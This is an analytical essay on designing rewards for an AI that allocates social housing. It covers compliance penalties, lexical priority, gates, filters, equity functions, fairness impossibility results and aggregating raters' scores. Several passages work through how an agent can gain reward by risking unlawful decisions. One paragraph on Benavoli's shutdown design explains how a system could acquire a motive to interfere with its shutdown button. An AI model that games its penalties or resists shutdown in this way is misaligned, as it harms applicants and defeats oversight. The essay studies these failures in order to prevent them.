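In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of caring about rights. One is to treat violations as a bad result and try to minimise their total. The other is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. In his example, an official could calm a murderous mob by punishing someone he knows is innocent. Minimising violations favours the punishment, because the mob would violate more rights than he would, but a side constraint forbids it.

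We can use his distinction to test penalties. Suppose the housing system loses 10 points for each unlawful refusal, and one unlawful refusal today would prevent five next month. The system would lose 10 points today but avoid losing 50 later, so it scores higher by breaking the law. Penalising the system only for its own refusals solves the problem if other landlords would make the five later ones, but not if the system would make them itself.

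A designer could discount later penalties so heavily that one breach now outweighs five at the next step. This requires a discount factor below 0.2, at which a task reward of 10 two steps ahead counts for less than 0.4, so the system would barely plan ahead. It is simpler to remove unlawful refusals from the list of available actions, so that no total can make the system choose one. Nozick's examples concern violations by other people, and it is less clear that someone must refuse to commit one breach when it would prevent them from committing five later. But a count of breaches is not enough for a city that wants its officials to obey the law today, whatever they expect to do next month.

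### The arithmetic of a large penalty

Suppose the city sets the penalty for a breach at 1,000 and no decision can gain more than 10 points on everything else. The system will never choose a certain breach over a lawful alternative. Now suppose a faster way of checking applications has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing an unlawful decision:

expected penalty = 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

Any gain above 1 outweighs this. If the city makes 1,000 decisions this way, it should expect one breach, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. Tests that cover only cases where the breach is certain would not reveal the problem, because the system would pass them all.

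A defender can fairly say that sensible people treat risk this way. The city already accepts some risk of unlawful decisions when it asks officers to work quickly, and eliminating that risk would mean housing nobody. But the exact size of the penalty then matters. A penalty of 10,000 would rule out any gain below 10 in the same case. Designers who choose 1,000 only because it seems large haven't decided how much risk is acceptable.

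When outcomes are certain, a penalty is large enough to give compliance strict priority if the compliance weight, multiplied by the smallest possible difference in compliance scores, exceeds the largest possible difference in the rest of the reward. In the housing reward, task, equity and ethics have weights totalling 0.8 and scores from 0 to 10, so together they can differ by at most 8. If compliance scores are whole numbers, the compliance weight must therefore be above 8, which is more than 40 times the present weight.

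This no longer holds when outcomes are uncertain, as is true of lexical rankings in general. Suppose compliance has a weight of 9 and task points have a weight of 0.4, and one policy gains two task points but has a 1 per cent chance of a breach that lowers compliance from 9 to 2. The expected loss is 0.01 × 7 × 9 = 0.63 and the gain is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the riskier policy has the higher expected reward.

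### A guarantee and its conditions

A large weight can still guarantee the right best policy in some environments. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, separate an agent's own task from two ethical rewards, a negative one for breaking norms and a positive one for praiseworthy acts. The total is

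R = task + w × (norms + praise)

They call a policy ethical if no other policy has a higher expected norm score or a higher expected praise score. They prove that some value of w makes every optimal policy ethical, provided that at least one ethical policy exists and the environment has finitely many states and actions. These optimal policies also do best on the task among the ethical policies.

The proof covers policies that never act at random, and a finite environment has only finitely many of these. Each unethical policy falls short of the ethical ones by some positive amount, so a large enough weight w ranks it below them. The largest weight needed for any one unethical policy is enough for all of them. The researchers also provide an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient weight. It takes the results that are best for some weight and compares the most ethical with the next most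 ethical.

A small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path illustrates this. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for reaching its destination. It gains 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin and loses 10 for throwing it at another agent. Three policies are optimal at different weights. The "unethical" policy throws the rubbish aside without regard for the other agent, the "regimented" policy avoids hitting the other agent, and the "ethical" policy also uses the bin as well as possible.

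| Policy | Task | Norms + praise | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.6 | Total at w = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5.00 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 1.12 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 1.20 | 2.03 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.40 | 1.79 | 2.03 | 2.29 |

The ethical policy is optimal at any weight above 0.7. The researchers trained an agent with a weight of 0.71, and it learned to take the rubbish to the bin.

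This guarantee doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who proved that, except in special cases, a single Markov reward can't reproduce a lexical ranking of all policies. The guarantee covers only the top of the ranking. No weight ranks every randomized policy correctly, but a randomized policy can't have a higher return than the best deterministic policy, because its return is an average of deterministic policies' returns.

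The difference matters if training stops before reaching the best policy. At a weight of 0.71, the ethical policy leads the regimented one by only about 0.01, so an agent could come very close to the maximum while following the wrong policy. At a weight of 5, the lead would be 5.16. The researchers prefer the smallest sufficient weight because it interferes least with the agent's learning, but a city that expects imperfect training has good reason to use a larger one.

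The condition that one policy does best on both ethical scores is also hard to meet. Suppose the only way to perform two praiseworthy acts, worth 10 each, is to break a norm with a penalty of 10. Breaking the norm then gains 20 and loses 10, so it earns more ethical reward than obeying, and increasing w widens the gap. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues say in a companion paper, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022), that some norms must be wholly fulfilled, and give the example of a shopping robot that should never steal. They also distinguish duties from acts that are good but not required, such as charity. Giving duties and these acts the same weight is safe only where they don't conflict.

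Even then, if every policy has some chance of breaking a norm, an ethical policy is one with the lowest expected penalty for breaches, so it may still break norms. The guarantee also depends on correct ethical rewards, and the algorithm needs a full description of the environment.

### Limits and Lagrange multipliers

Constrained optimisation starts from a different question. Instead of choosing a penalty, the city chooses how many breaches it will tolerate:

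maximise expected task return, subject to expected breaches ≤ d

A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty per breach that changes during training.

1. Train the system on its task reward minus λ for each breach.
2. Measure how often it breaks the law.
3. Raise λ if breaches exceed the limit, and lower it if they are below the limit, but never below zero.
4. Repeat until the average number of breaches settles at or below the limit.

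The method still uses a penalty, but the limit on breaches determines its size. Suppose a fast policy scores 9 on the task with 10 breaches per 1,000 allocations, and a careful policy scores 5 with none. They tie if the penalty is 0.4 for each breach per 1,000 allocations, because 9 − 10 × 0.4 = 5. If the limit is 2 breaches per 1,000, the best permitted policy uses the fast policy a fifth of the time, for an average task score of 5.8. No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only best policy. The fast policy is best below 0.4, the careful one is best above 0.4, and every mixture ties at exactly 0.4. In training, the penalty λ may keep moving above and below 0.4, so engineers may have to average several versions of the policy to get the right mixture.

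If the limit is zero, any penalty above 0.4 selects the careful policy, and the method resembles the guarantee in the rubbish game. A limit above zero is harder to defend morally. The city's plan would allow two applicants in every thousand to receive unlawful decisions, and each could object that the law protects individuals, not averages. A limit above zero makes sense for accidental breaches the city can't prevent, but not as an allowance to use up.

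### Priorities that no gain can outweigh

Lexical priority allows no such exchange, because task scores count only when options tie exactly on compliance. Exact ties are rare when training produces noisy estimates.

Allowing a small tolerance in compliance scores can make the ranking circular. Suppose policies P, Q and S have compliance scores of 9.00, 8.99 and 8.98 and task scores of 1, 2 and 3. If the city treats compliance differences of up to 0.01 as ties, Q beats P on task score and S beats Q. But P beats S on compliance, because their compliance scores differ by 0.02. The city can avoid the circle by replacing strict priority with a limit, so that it accepts every policy within 0.01 of the best available compliance score and compares those policies by task score.

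Utility theory can also express strict priority by using more than ordinary numbers. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that if we add any positive amount to itself often enough, the total exceeds any number we choose. Enough small gains therefore always outweigh a penalty. Non-Archimedean utilities drop this property. One way to write them is

U = compliance × ω + task

where ω is larger than every ordinary number. To compare two gambles, we average compliance and task separately, and consider task only if average compliance is equal. A 0.1 per cent chance of a breach then outweighs any task gain, because 0.001 × ω is still larger than every ordinary number. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom.

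Benavoli and colleagues apply this idea to designing an AI system that shuts down when a person presses a button, never tries to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. If preferences about the shutdown are independent of preferences about the task, the system's utility is the sum of a shutdown value and a task value. Shutting down then has the same value whatever the person has asked for, which gives the system a motive to interfere with the button. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the value of shutting down depend on the instruction, and give obedience to that instruction lexical priority over the task, so that no task is valuable enough to justify ignoring it. They suggest that a developer's instructions to a language model could have the same priority over a user's.

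This prevents gains from outweighing a violation, even under risk, but the result is no longer a single ordinary number. Engineers have to either learn the levels separately or approximate ω with a large finite weight, which again lets large enough gains outweigh a violation, as in the previous examples.

### Gates and multipliers

With a gate, the rest of the score counts only if the system complies. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare AI investment advisers in tests with simulated investors. If an adviser fails the compliance requirement at any point, its total is zero. Otherwise, its total is a weighted sum of scores for investment results, business value and the content of its advice. Under the same rule, the housing reward would give 0 to option A and 6.4 to option B.

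Gong and colleagues use the gate to evaluate advisers, but it would be weaker than it looks if used as a training reward. Suppose a policy scores 6.6 when it obeys the law but breaks it 3 per cent of the time. Its average score is 0.97 × 6.6 = 6.402, which beats a policy that always obeys the law and scores 6.4. The gate takes away only the points the system would otherwise have earned, so it deters a policy from risking a breach much less than a penalty of 1,000 would. If lawful scores can be negative, a breach could even improve the score by raising it to zero.

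Some designs reduce the score gradually. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks whether AI agents use only the information they may access, and multiplies each agent's score by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of violations. The multiplier is 0.56 at a violation rate of 25 per cent and 0.25 at 50 per cent. In one group of test questions, a rate of 12.4 per cent lowered the average score from 0.468 to 0.359. Flynt intends the multiplier to stop accurate answers from making up for many violations, and at high rates it does. But an agent that scores 0.9 with a violation rate of 10 per cent still gets 0.729, more than an agent that scores 0.7 with no violations. Flynt also reports the unadjusted score and the violation rates, so readers can tell these agents apart.

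*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) treats mandatory rules and social norms differently. A filter blocks any action that breaks a safety or legal rule and substitutes the closest permitted one. The system learns social norms from records of human behaviour. It may break them, but doing so lowers its reputation, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies its positive task rewards. A low reputation also makes negative rewards up to twice as large. The reputation recovers as the system follows the norms.

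The penalty for breaking a social norm depends on how quickly the agent's reputation recovers. In one test, an agent can break a norm by taking a shortcut across a lawn to reach a goal worth 100. If four compliant steps fully restore its reputation, it receives all 100 and the shortcut has a return of about 86. If recovery is slightly slower, it receives only 26 for the goal and the return is about 15. In a traffic simulation, an agent that could recover in 15 steps broke the norms more often than one that needed 45. The mandatory rules have no such penalty, because the filter never lets the system break them.

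A filter is the closest of these designs to Nozick's side constraints, but it can only block actions that somebody has identified in advance as unlawful. It can't block an allocation that becomes unlawful because an applicant's medical form was out of date.

### The costs of strictness

Strict (lexical) priority works badly when every option has some risk of breaking the law. Suppose one allocation has a 0.0010 per cent chance of doing so and another has a 0.0011 per cent chance, because it involves an extra form. The rule selects the first, even if the second would house a family in far greater need. Exact ties in risk hardly ever occur, so the task score would almost never affect a decision. If the law sets no deadline for letting a flat, leaving it empty might carry the least legal risk.

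The natural response is to ignore risks below some threshold, but Frank Jackson and Michael Smith object in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that acts can each be below the threshold and together exceed it. Suppose the city permits any decision with a risk of up to 1 per cent of being unlawful. Two independent decisions with a risk of 0.8 per cent each are both permitted, but the chance that at least one is unlawful is about 1.6 per cent. If the threshold also applies to pairs, the city may make either decision but not both. A limit on breaches per year avoids this by covering all the decisions together, but the city then has to divide the permitted risk between applicants.

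Duties can also conflict. The law might require the city to house a homeless family tonight and forbid it to rent out a flat without a safety certificate, when the only vacant flat has none. A gate gives both options zero, and a filter leaves the system with no options. Varys and colleagues let social norms give way to mandatory rules, but this doesn't help when two mandatory rules conflict. Finite penalties do better, because the system can use them to choose the less serious breach. They also allow exceptions in a disaster. Even Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or may give way to prevent a catastrophe. The city could instead rank its duties in advance, or have the system refer conflicts to an officer.

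Some duties arise only after a breach. If the city has unlawfully refused an applicant, it may have to tell her, reconsider her case and compensate her. A gate that sets the reward for the whole period to zero leaves the system no incentive to do any of this. The reputation score in *HAVA* rises with every compliant step, whether or not the agent has repaired the damage.

A designer could reward the repair, but the reward should be smaller than the penalty for the breach. If the penalty is 10 and the reward is 12, the system gains 2 each time it wrongs somebody and makes amends. If the reward is 6, the system still has a reason to make amends, but it loses 4 overall. A large enough gain on the task could outweigh that loss, so the city would also need a filter to block actions it knows are unlawful. The penalty would then apply only to breaches the filter couldn't predict, and its size would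 determine how much the system does to avoid them.

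## Equity: a property of distributions and histories

The city's equality officer can't always tell whether an allocation is fair by looking at it alone, though the city's lawyers can often tell that way whether it is lawful. Suppose Ann, from the north of the city, and Ben, from the south, have equally urgent needs and only one flat is vacant. The officer thinks Ben should get it if the last ten flats all went to the north, and Ann should if they all went to the south. The flat and the applicants are the same in both cases, so a fixed equity score for housing Ann would be wrong in at least one of them.

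If the state records how many flats each district has had, the reward can depend on those totals, just as recording the first applicant's answer made it possible to reward consistency. The designer still has to decide how to turn the totals into a score, when to calculate it and how far back to look.

### When to measure fairness

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. In one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, then country B receives the same. In the other, each country receives 10,000 doses a month. Each country receives 40,000 doses in total under either plan, but under the cheaper "A first" plan, country B waits two months longer for its first delivery.

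A score based on the final totals can't distinguish the plans. Suppose the designer instead takes the smaller of the two countries' totals at the end of each month, in thousands of doses, and adds up the four results.

| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Equal shipments | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

Alamdari and colleagues distinguish long-term fairness, which is checked once at the end, from periodic fairness, which is checked regularly. The checks can also follow events, such as the delivery of every millionth vaccine dose. COVAX, the international programme that shared out Covid-19 vaccines, wanted participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

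But monthly scores like these don't record which country was behind. If A leads for two months and B then leads for two, someone might say the advantages cancel out. To allow for this, Alamdari and colleagues also add up how far each country is above or below the average at each check. Under the "A first" plan, A is ahead by 10, 20, 10 and 0 thousand doses, a total of 40. By this measure, B would have to be ahead for a while in later deliveries to make up for its wait, even though both countries have already received the same number of doses.

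### Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest way to score a distribution is to add up how well off everyone is. The best-known argument for doing so comes from John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The argument applies to a fixed group of people and has three premises.

1. The overall ranking of gambles, from better to worse, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
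2. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.
4. The overall utility of a gamble is therefore a weighted sum of its utilities for each person, with every weight above zero.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer imagines having the same chance of being any member of society and so prefers whatever gives the highest average utility. According to Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), the philosopher John Rawls rejected both the equal probabilities and the use of expected utility here. Rawls thought that people who didn't know their place in society would choose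 the arrangement that is best for its worst-off members.

If the premises are true, the reward should have no separate term for equality of utility. With equal weights, utilities of 5 for Ann and 5 for Ben are as good as 10 and 0. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about what goals to give a powerful AI, accepts this and argues that intuitions about distributing good things aren't a reliable guide to distributing utility, and should give way to the axioms if they conflict. This argument has some merit, because £1,000 usually helps a poor tenant more than a rich one. A sum of utilities already favours giving the money to the poor tenant, and a bonus for equality might count the same consideration twice.

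Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark object that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion needs numbers that measure how much better one thing is than another. The theorem's utilities represent rankings of gambles and need not increase in proportion to well-being. Suppose caution is good for Ann and Ben, so that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One plan gives them well-being of 16 and 0, and another gives them 9 and 4. The first plan is more unequal and has more total well-being (16 against 13), but it has less total utility (4 + 0 against 3 + 2).

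In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves calls this criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" didn't refer to a single exact scale, so Harsanyi had no established quantity to confuse with utility. He proposed a way to make the word precise and showed what followed. This is a reasonable defence of Harsanyi, but it doesn't help a city that adds up scores from a form. The theorem supports adding the scores only if they reflect which gambles are good for each tenant, and few forms test for that.

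The third premise is also less secure when people disagree about probabilities. Ann might support a new estate because she expects a tram line to reach it, and Ben because he expects that none will. Both favour the estate, but at least one of them is likely to be disappointed. Mongin and Pivato explain that a society can respect people's agreement both before and after the uncertainty ends if everyone uses the same probabilities, but the two aims conflict when their probabilities differ.

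### Fair chances and fair results

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the first premise in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Suppose the city thinks housing Ann and housing Ben are equally good. The independence axiom then requires it to think that tossing a coin between them is as good as choosing Ann, since both results of the toss are equally good. Diamond argued that the toss is better because it gives both of them a chance.

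Let the flat be worth 1 to whoever gets it, and suppose the city could also divide it into two studios worth 0.4 each. There are two ways to apply the rule that the worst-off person comes first:

fairness of chances = min(average share for Ann, average share for Ben)

fairness of results = average of min(Ann's share, Ben's share)

| Option | Shares for Ann and Ben | Average total | Fairness of chances | Fairness of results |
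|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Ann | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Build two studios | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the toss, each person's expected share is half a flat, so the smaller expected share is 0.5. But one of them always gets nothing, so the expected smaller share is 0. A designer who cares about chances should toss the coin, and one who cares about results should build the studios. The equity function measures chances if it is placed outside the expectation, so that it applies to people's average shares, and results if it is placed inside, so that it applies to each possible result before averaging. Skalse and Abate put it outside in their rule about the worst-off district, while Alamdari and colleagues put it inside.

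The difference shrinks when there are many flats. If the city tosses a coin for each of 100 flats, the district that gets fewer gets about 46 on average, while alternating would guarantee each district 50. With a single flat or a rare transplant organ, there are no later allocations to even out the result.

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that people who choose on behalf of society should be at least as rational as people who choose for themselves. He concluded that they should not violate the independence axiom either. But this assumes that the axiom is as plausible for society as it is for one person. Someone gambling alone will live with only one of the results, and may reasonably ignore the others. Ben, however, can complain that the city owed him a chance, which is a complaint about results that might have happened.

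Defenders of the axiom can count the complaint as part of the result. If Ben loses 0.2 when he never had a chance at the flat, housing Ann directly is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in total, while the toss is still worth 1, so the toss ranks higher under an ordinary sum. But "Ann has the flat" is then no longer a full description of the result, which must also include whether there was a toss, and someone has to make a judgement about fairness to set Ben's utility.

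Diamond's view needs a similar record to avoid endless coin tosses. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, giving her the flat would leave Ben with no remaining chance, so a system that considers only future chances would keep tossing. It can stop only if it has a record that Ben had his chance.

### Three equity functions

Worst-off first is one of several functions that designers use. Another is the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's shares together. A third, the Gini index, measures inequality. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) explains that the index runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for perfect inequality. It equals the sum of the gaps between every pair of shares, divided by the number of people times the total of all shares.

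Suppose four plans would give three districts the following numbers of flats. The last column multiplies the average share by 1 minus the Gini index, a common way to combine the size and equality of the shares.

| Plan | Flats | Total | Smallest share | Nash product | Gini index | Average × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 64 | 0 | 4.00 |
| L | 5, 5, 12 | 22 | 5 | 300 | 0.21 | 5.78 |
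| M | 4, 10, 10 | 24 | 4 | 400 | 0.17 | 6.67 |
| N | 1, 8, 21 | 30 | 1 | 168 | 0.44 | 5.56 |

Four familiar measures each put a different plan first. Plan N has the highest total, L ranks first when the worst-off take priority, M has the highest Nash product, and K ranks first on the Gini index alone.

K is hard to defend, since every district gets fewer flats than under L. A score that measures only inequality can improve when a city makes everyone worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Worst-off first avoids this but counts only the worst-off district, so it ranks L above M because that district gets one more flat, although M houses two more households in total. The combined Gini score in the last column is less extreme. For three districts, it equals a weighted sum of their shares, with weights of 5/9 for the smallest, 3/9 for the middle one and 1/9 for the largest. Each district's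 weight depends on its rank, so it changes when the rank does, unlike a fixed weight on a named district.

The Nash product is zero whenever anyone has nothing, however well the others do. Programmers often add 1 to every share to avoid this, but that can change which distribution ranks higher. Shares of 1 and 3 have a product of 3, while shares of 0 and 8 have a product of 0. After adding 1, the products are 2 × 4 = 8 and 1 × 9 = 9, so the distribution that leaves one person with nothing now ranks higher.

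### Systems that learn from equity scores

Alamdari and colleagues trained a system on a Nash score of this kind. In the simulation, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps, and the system gives it to one of five customers, some of whom may not be at the counter. The reward is the logarithm of the Nash product of the customers' doughnut counts so far, with 1 added to each count. If the chosen customer is absent, the doughnut is wasted and the reward is 0.

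The system has to store all five counts, and so many combinations are possible that it rarely meets the same one twice. The method, FairQCM, therefore reuses each experience. After every step, it calculates what the reward would have been if the earlier counts had been different, and learns from these hypothetical cases as well. It reached higher Nash scores than the other learning methods tested, including a neural network that had to learn what to store. It also did best in a lending simulation, where a larger gap between the numbers of loans two groups had received meant a lower reward. Every method in that simulation met the bank's profit target of 10 per cent.

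Both simulations were short. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows what can go wrong over longer periods. Its system distributes two resources among ten recipients at each step. Two recipients always benefit a great deal, so a system that maximised only total benefit would keep choosing them. The reward weights the benefit at each step by 0.1 and the change in an equity function by 0.9. The equity function is either the smallest share or the Nash product.

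Kumar and Yeoh compared systems with different memories. A system that remembered everyone's full totals learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it was no fairer than one with no memory at all. They blame the totals, which grow without limit and keep taking the system into situations it has never seen. Their alternative is a memory that fades:

new total = γ × old total + latest share

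If γ is 0.99, a past share loses half its weight after about 69 steps, and no total can exceed 100 times the largest single share. Systems with fading memories learned to share fairly even in the longest runs, although the best value of γ depended on the equity function. Using the smallest share as the equity function required a longer memory than using the Nash product, because the smallest share changes only when the worst-off recipient gains something.

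This is good evidence that complete memories make learning harder, but weaker evidence that they make it impossible, because each system trained for a million steps, which is only 100 runs of 10,000 steps. One of the designs tested by Alamdari and colleagues stores how far each recipient is ahead of the last-placed one, which would also keep the numbers small while the shares stay close together.

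Kumar and Yeoh also defend forgetting on moral grounds. Suppose Ann's district is alone in a housing scheme for ten rounds before Ben's joins. A system that remembers every round and puts the worst-off district first would give every flat to Ben's district until it had caught up, although nobody had treated it unfairly. A fading memory shortens this period. But if the city had unlawfully shut Ben's district out for those ten rounds, its claim would fade just as quickly. Kumar and Yeoh cite research showing that people become more forgiving as time passes, but this doesn't establish that a city may disregard what it owes. Choosing γ is partly a judgement about how long a past injustice should count, and using one value for all cases means treating a district that joined late the same as one that was shut out.

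The factory system in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* avoids the question by looking back over one schedule only. Its designers score fairness at the end because even the last assignment can change whether the schedule is fair. They work out how much each worker liked their tasks on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate

fairness = 1 − 4 × variance of the workers' averages

Two workers with averages of 0.5 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.04, so the schedule scores 0.84 for equity. A schedule that everyone dislikes equally scores a perfect 1, and only the separate preference score lowers its reward. A reward that arrives only after the last of 83 assignments is also harder to learn from. The designers set the discount factor to 1, because a factor of 0.99 would reduce that reward to 44 per cent of its value.

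Ten experts liked the worker assignments, rating them 8.47 out of 10 on average. These ratings don't show that the fairness score made the assignments fairer, because every version of the reward included that score and the comparison of methods lists the workers' average experience, preference and resilience but no fairness results.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

To use an equity function, the city must know what each person or district received. Many decisions depend on predictions instead, and common definitions of fairness can then contradict each other. Suppose a system flags applicants as likely to fall behind with the rent, and the city refuses them a flat. The system assesses 100 people from each of two groups.

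| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall behind | 50 | 20 |
| Would fall behind and get a flag | 40 | 16 |
| Would pay but get a flag | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-payers missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of reliable payers refused | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally accurate in both groups, and the system misses the same share of non-payers. But a reliable payer in group 1 is four times as likely to be refused as one in group 2. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why this happens. If p is the share of a group that would fall behind, a the share of flags that are correct and m the share of non-payers missed, then

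share of payers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a × (1 − m)

If a and m are the same for both groups but p is not, the share of payers refused must differ between the groups, unless every flag is correct or the system catches nobody. If the city managed to lower the share of payers refused in group 1 to 5 per cent without missing more non-payers, 94 per cent of the flags in group 1 would be correct, against 80 per cent in group 2, so a flag would no longer be equally strong evidence of non-payment in both groups.

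Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three requirements: a score of 30 per cent should mean a 30 per cent risk in each group, the average score of people who would fall behind should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who would pay. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have the same rate of arrears.

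The results explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker replied that the ratings were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true, because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

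An "equity score" for the housing system therefore favours some people over others, even before anyone chooses its weight. If it penalises the gap in wrongful refusals, it favours reliable payers in group 1. If it penalises the gap in the accuracy of flags, it favours officers who want a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. The lending score used by Alamdari and colleagues penalises neither gap, since it compares only the numbers of loans. A designer who averages several criteria has to decide how large a gap in accuracy is as bad as one more wrongful refusal. The rates of arrears may themselves result from unfairness, for instance if landlords have charged group 1 higher rents.

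### One number for a whole history

A defender of scalar reward can accept all of this and reply that a suitable score is still one number. The city chooses an equity function, however nonlinear, applies it to everything that has happened, and trains the system to raise the average result. The score is then a utility for whole histories, so the city can reward each step by how much it changes the score, as Kumar and Yeoh do, if the state contains the totals needed to compute it.

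The defence succeeds for fairness of results. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward usually can't reproduce a worst-off-first rule, but their proof concerns a rule about expected returns, which measure chances rather than results. The defence does require dropping the equity line from the original form, where an officer marked each allocation separately and the designer added up her marks. The officer would instead have to judge whole histories or help choose the function that scores them.

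Fair chances are harder to capture, because a score that depends only on who was housed can't rank a coin toss above both of its results. The city would have to record draws as part of the history and reward the system for holding them. It would have to limit this reward to draws between applicants with equal claims, or the system could earn it by drawing lots between a homeless family and a couple who want a spare room.

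## Merging the verdicts of many judges

A city would rarely let one officer decide what counts as equity. Suppose it asks two panels of six officers to score allocations from 0 to 10. Everyone on the first panel gives an allocation 5. On the second, three officers give a different allocation 0 and three give it 10. Both averages are 5, so the two allocations get the same reward if it is based on averages.

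The second panel could have split for several reasons. Some officers may have misread the file, in which case the city should ask them to reread it. Averaging reduces the effect of small, unrelated mistakes because they tend to cancel out. If each officer's score is typically off by 2 points, the average of 100 scores is typically off by only 0.2.

The officers may instead speak for different interests. If three represent the district that gets the flats and three the district that loses them, 0 and 10 may both be accurate reports, and the city has to decide how to share the flats. Or the officers may disagree on principle, with three thinking the city may favour local families and three thinking it must not. An average score of 5 then represents a view that no officer holds, and asking more officers would only make the average more precise.

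Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write that standard training on human preferences treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. They survey research that applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

### Arrow's theorem and comparisons between people

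The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known result in that field in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Suppose two or more judges each rank three or more options, and we want a rule that turns their rankings into a collective one. Arrow set four conditions:

1. The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete, transitive ranking.
2. If every judge ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
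3. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how the judges rank those two.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a judge whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others think.

No rule meets all four. Majority voting on each pair fails the first. Suppose three officers rank three ways of allocating flats, from best to worst. The first ranks them need, application date, lottery; the second ranks them date, lottery, need; and the third ranks them lottery, need, date. By two votes to one, need beats date, date beats lottery, and lottery beats need, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each officer's ranking is consistent.

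Scores contain more information than rankings, but averaging them avoids the theorem only if we can compare the gaps in one person's scores with the gaps in another's. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that knowing the size of each person's gaps is not enough without comparisons between people. Different kinds of comparison permit different rules for combining scores.

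| What we can compare | Rule that becomes available |
|---|---|
| Only the order of each person's options | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Gaps within each person's scores | Still none |
| One person's gaps with another's | Adding up the scores |
| One person's level with another's | Worst-off first |

The second row resembles Ebert and Welsch's result that when the scores in an environmental index each have their own unit and zero point, the only rankings left are those that follow a single score. If each score comes from a different judge, the ranking follows one judge, who is Arrow's dictator.

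Ratings don't show whether a judge with more extreme scores cares more than the others or just uses more of the scale, and the result can depend on which we assume. Suppose one officer rates a new allocation rule 9 and the old rule 1. Her two colleagues both rate the new rule 5, but one rates the old rule 6 and the other rates it 7. The new rule wins on average, 6.3 to 4.7. But if the city rescales each officer's scores so that the lower one becomes 0 and the higher one becomes 1, the old rule wins by 2 to 1. Averaging the original scores assumes that the first officer's gap of 8 matters eight times as much as a colleague's gap of 1, while rescaling assumes that all three officers' gaps matter equally.

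Sen later distinguished combining people's interests from combining their judgements. If the scores measure how much each tenant gains, a larger gain is a reason to give that tenant's score more influence. It is less clear why an officer's opinion about fairness should count for more because she holds it more strongly.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

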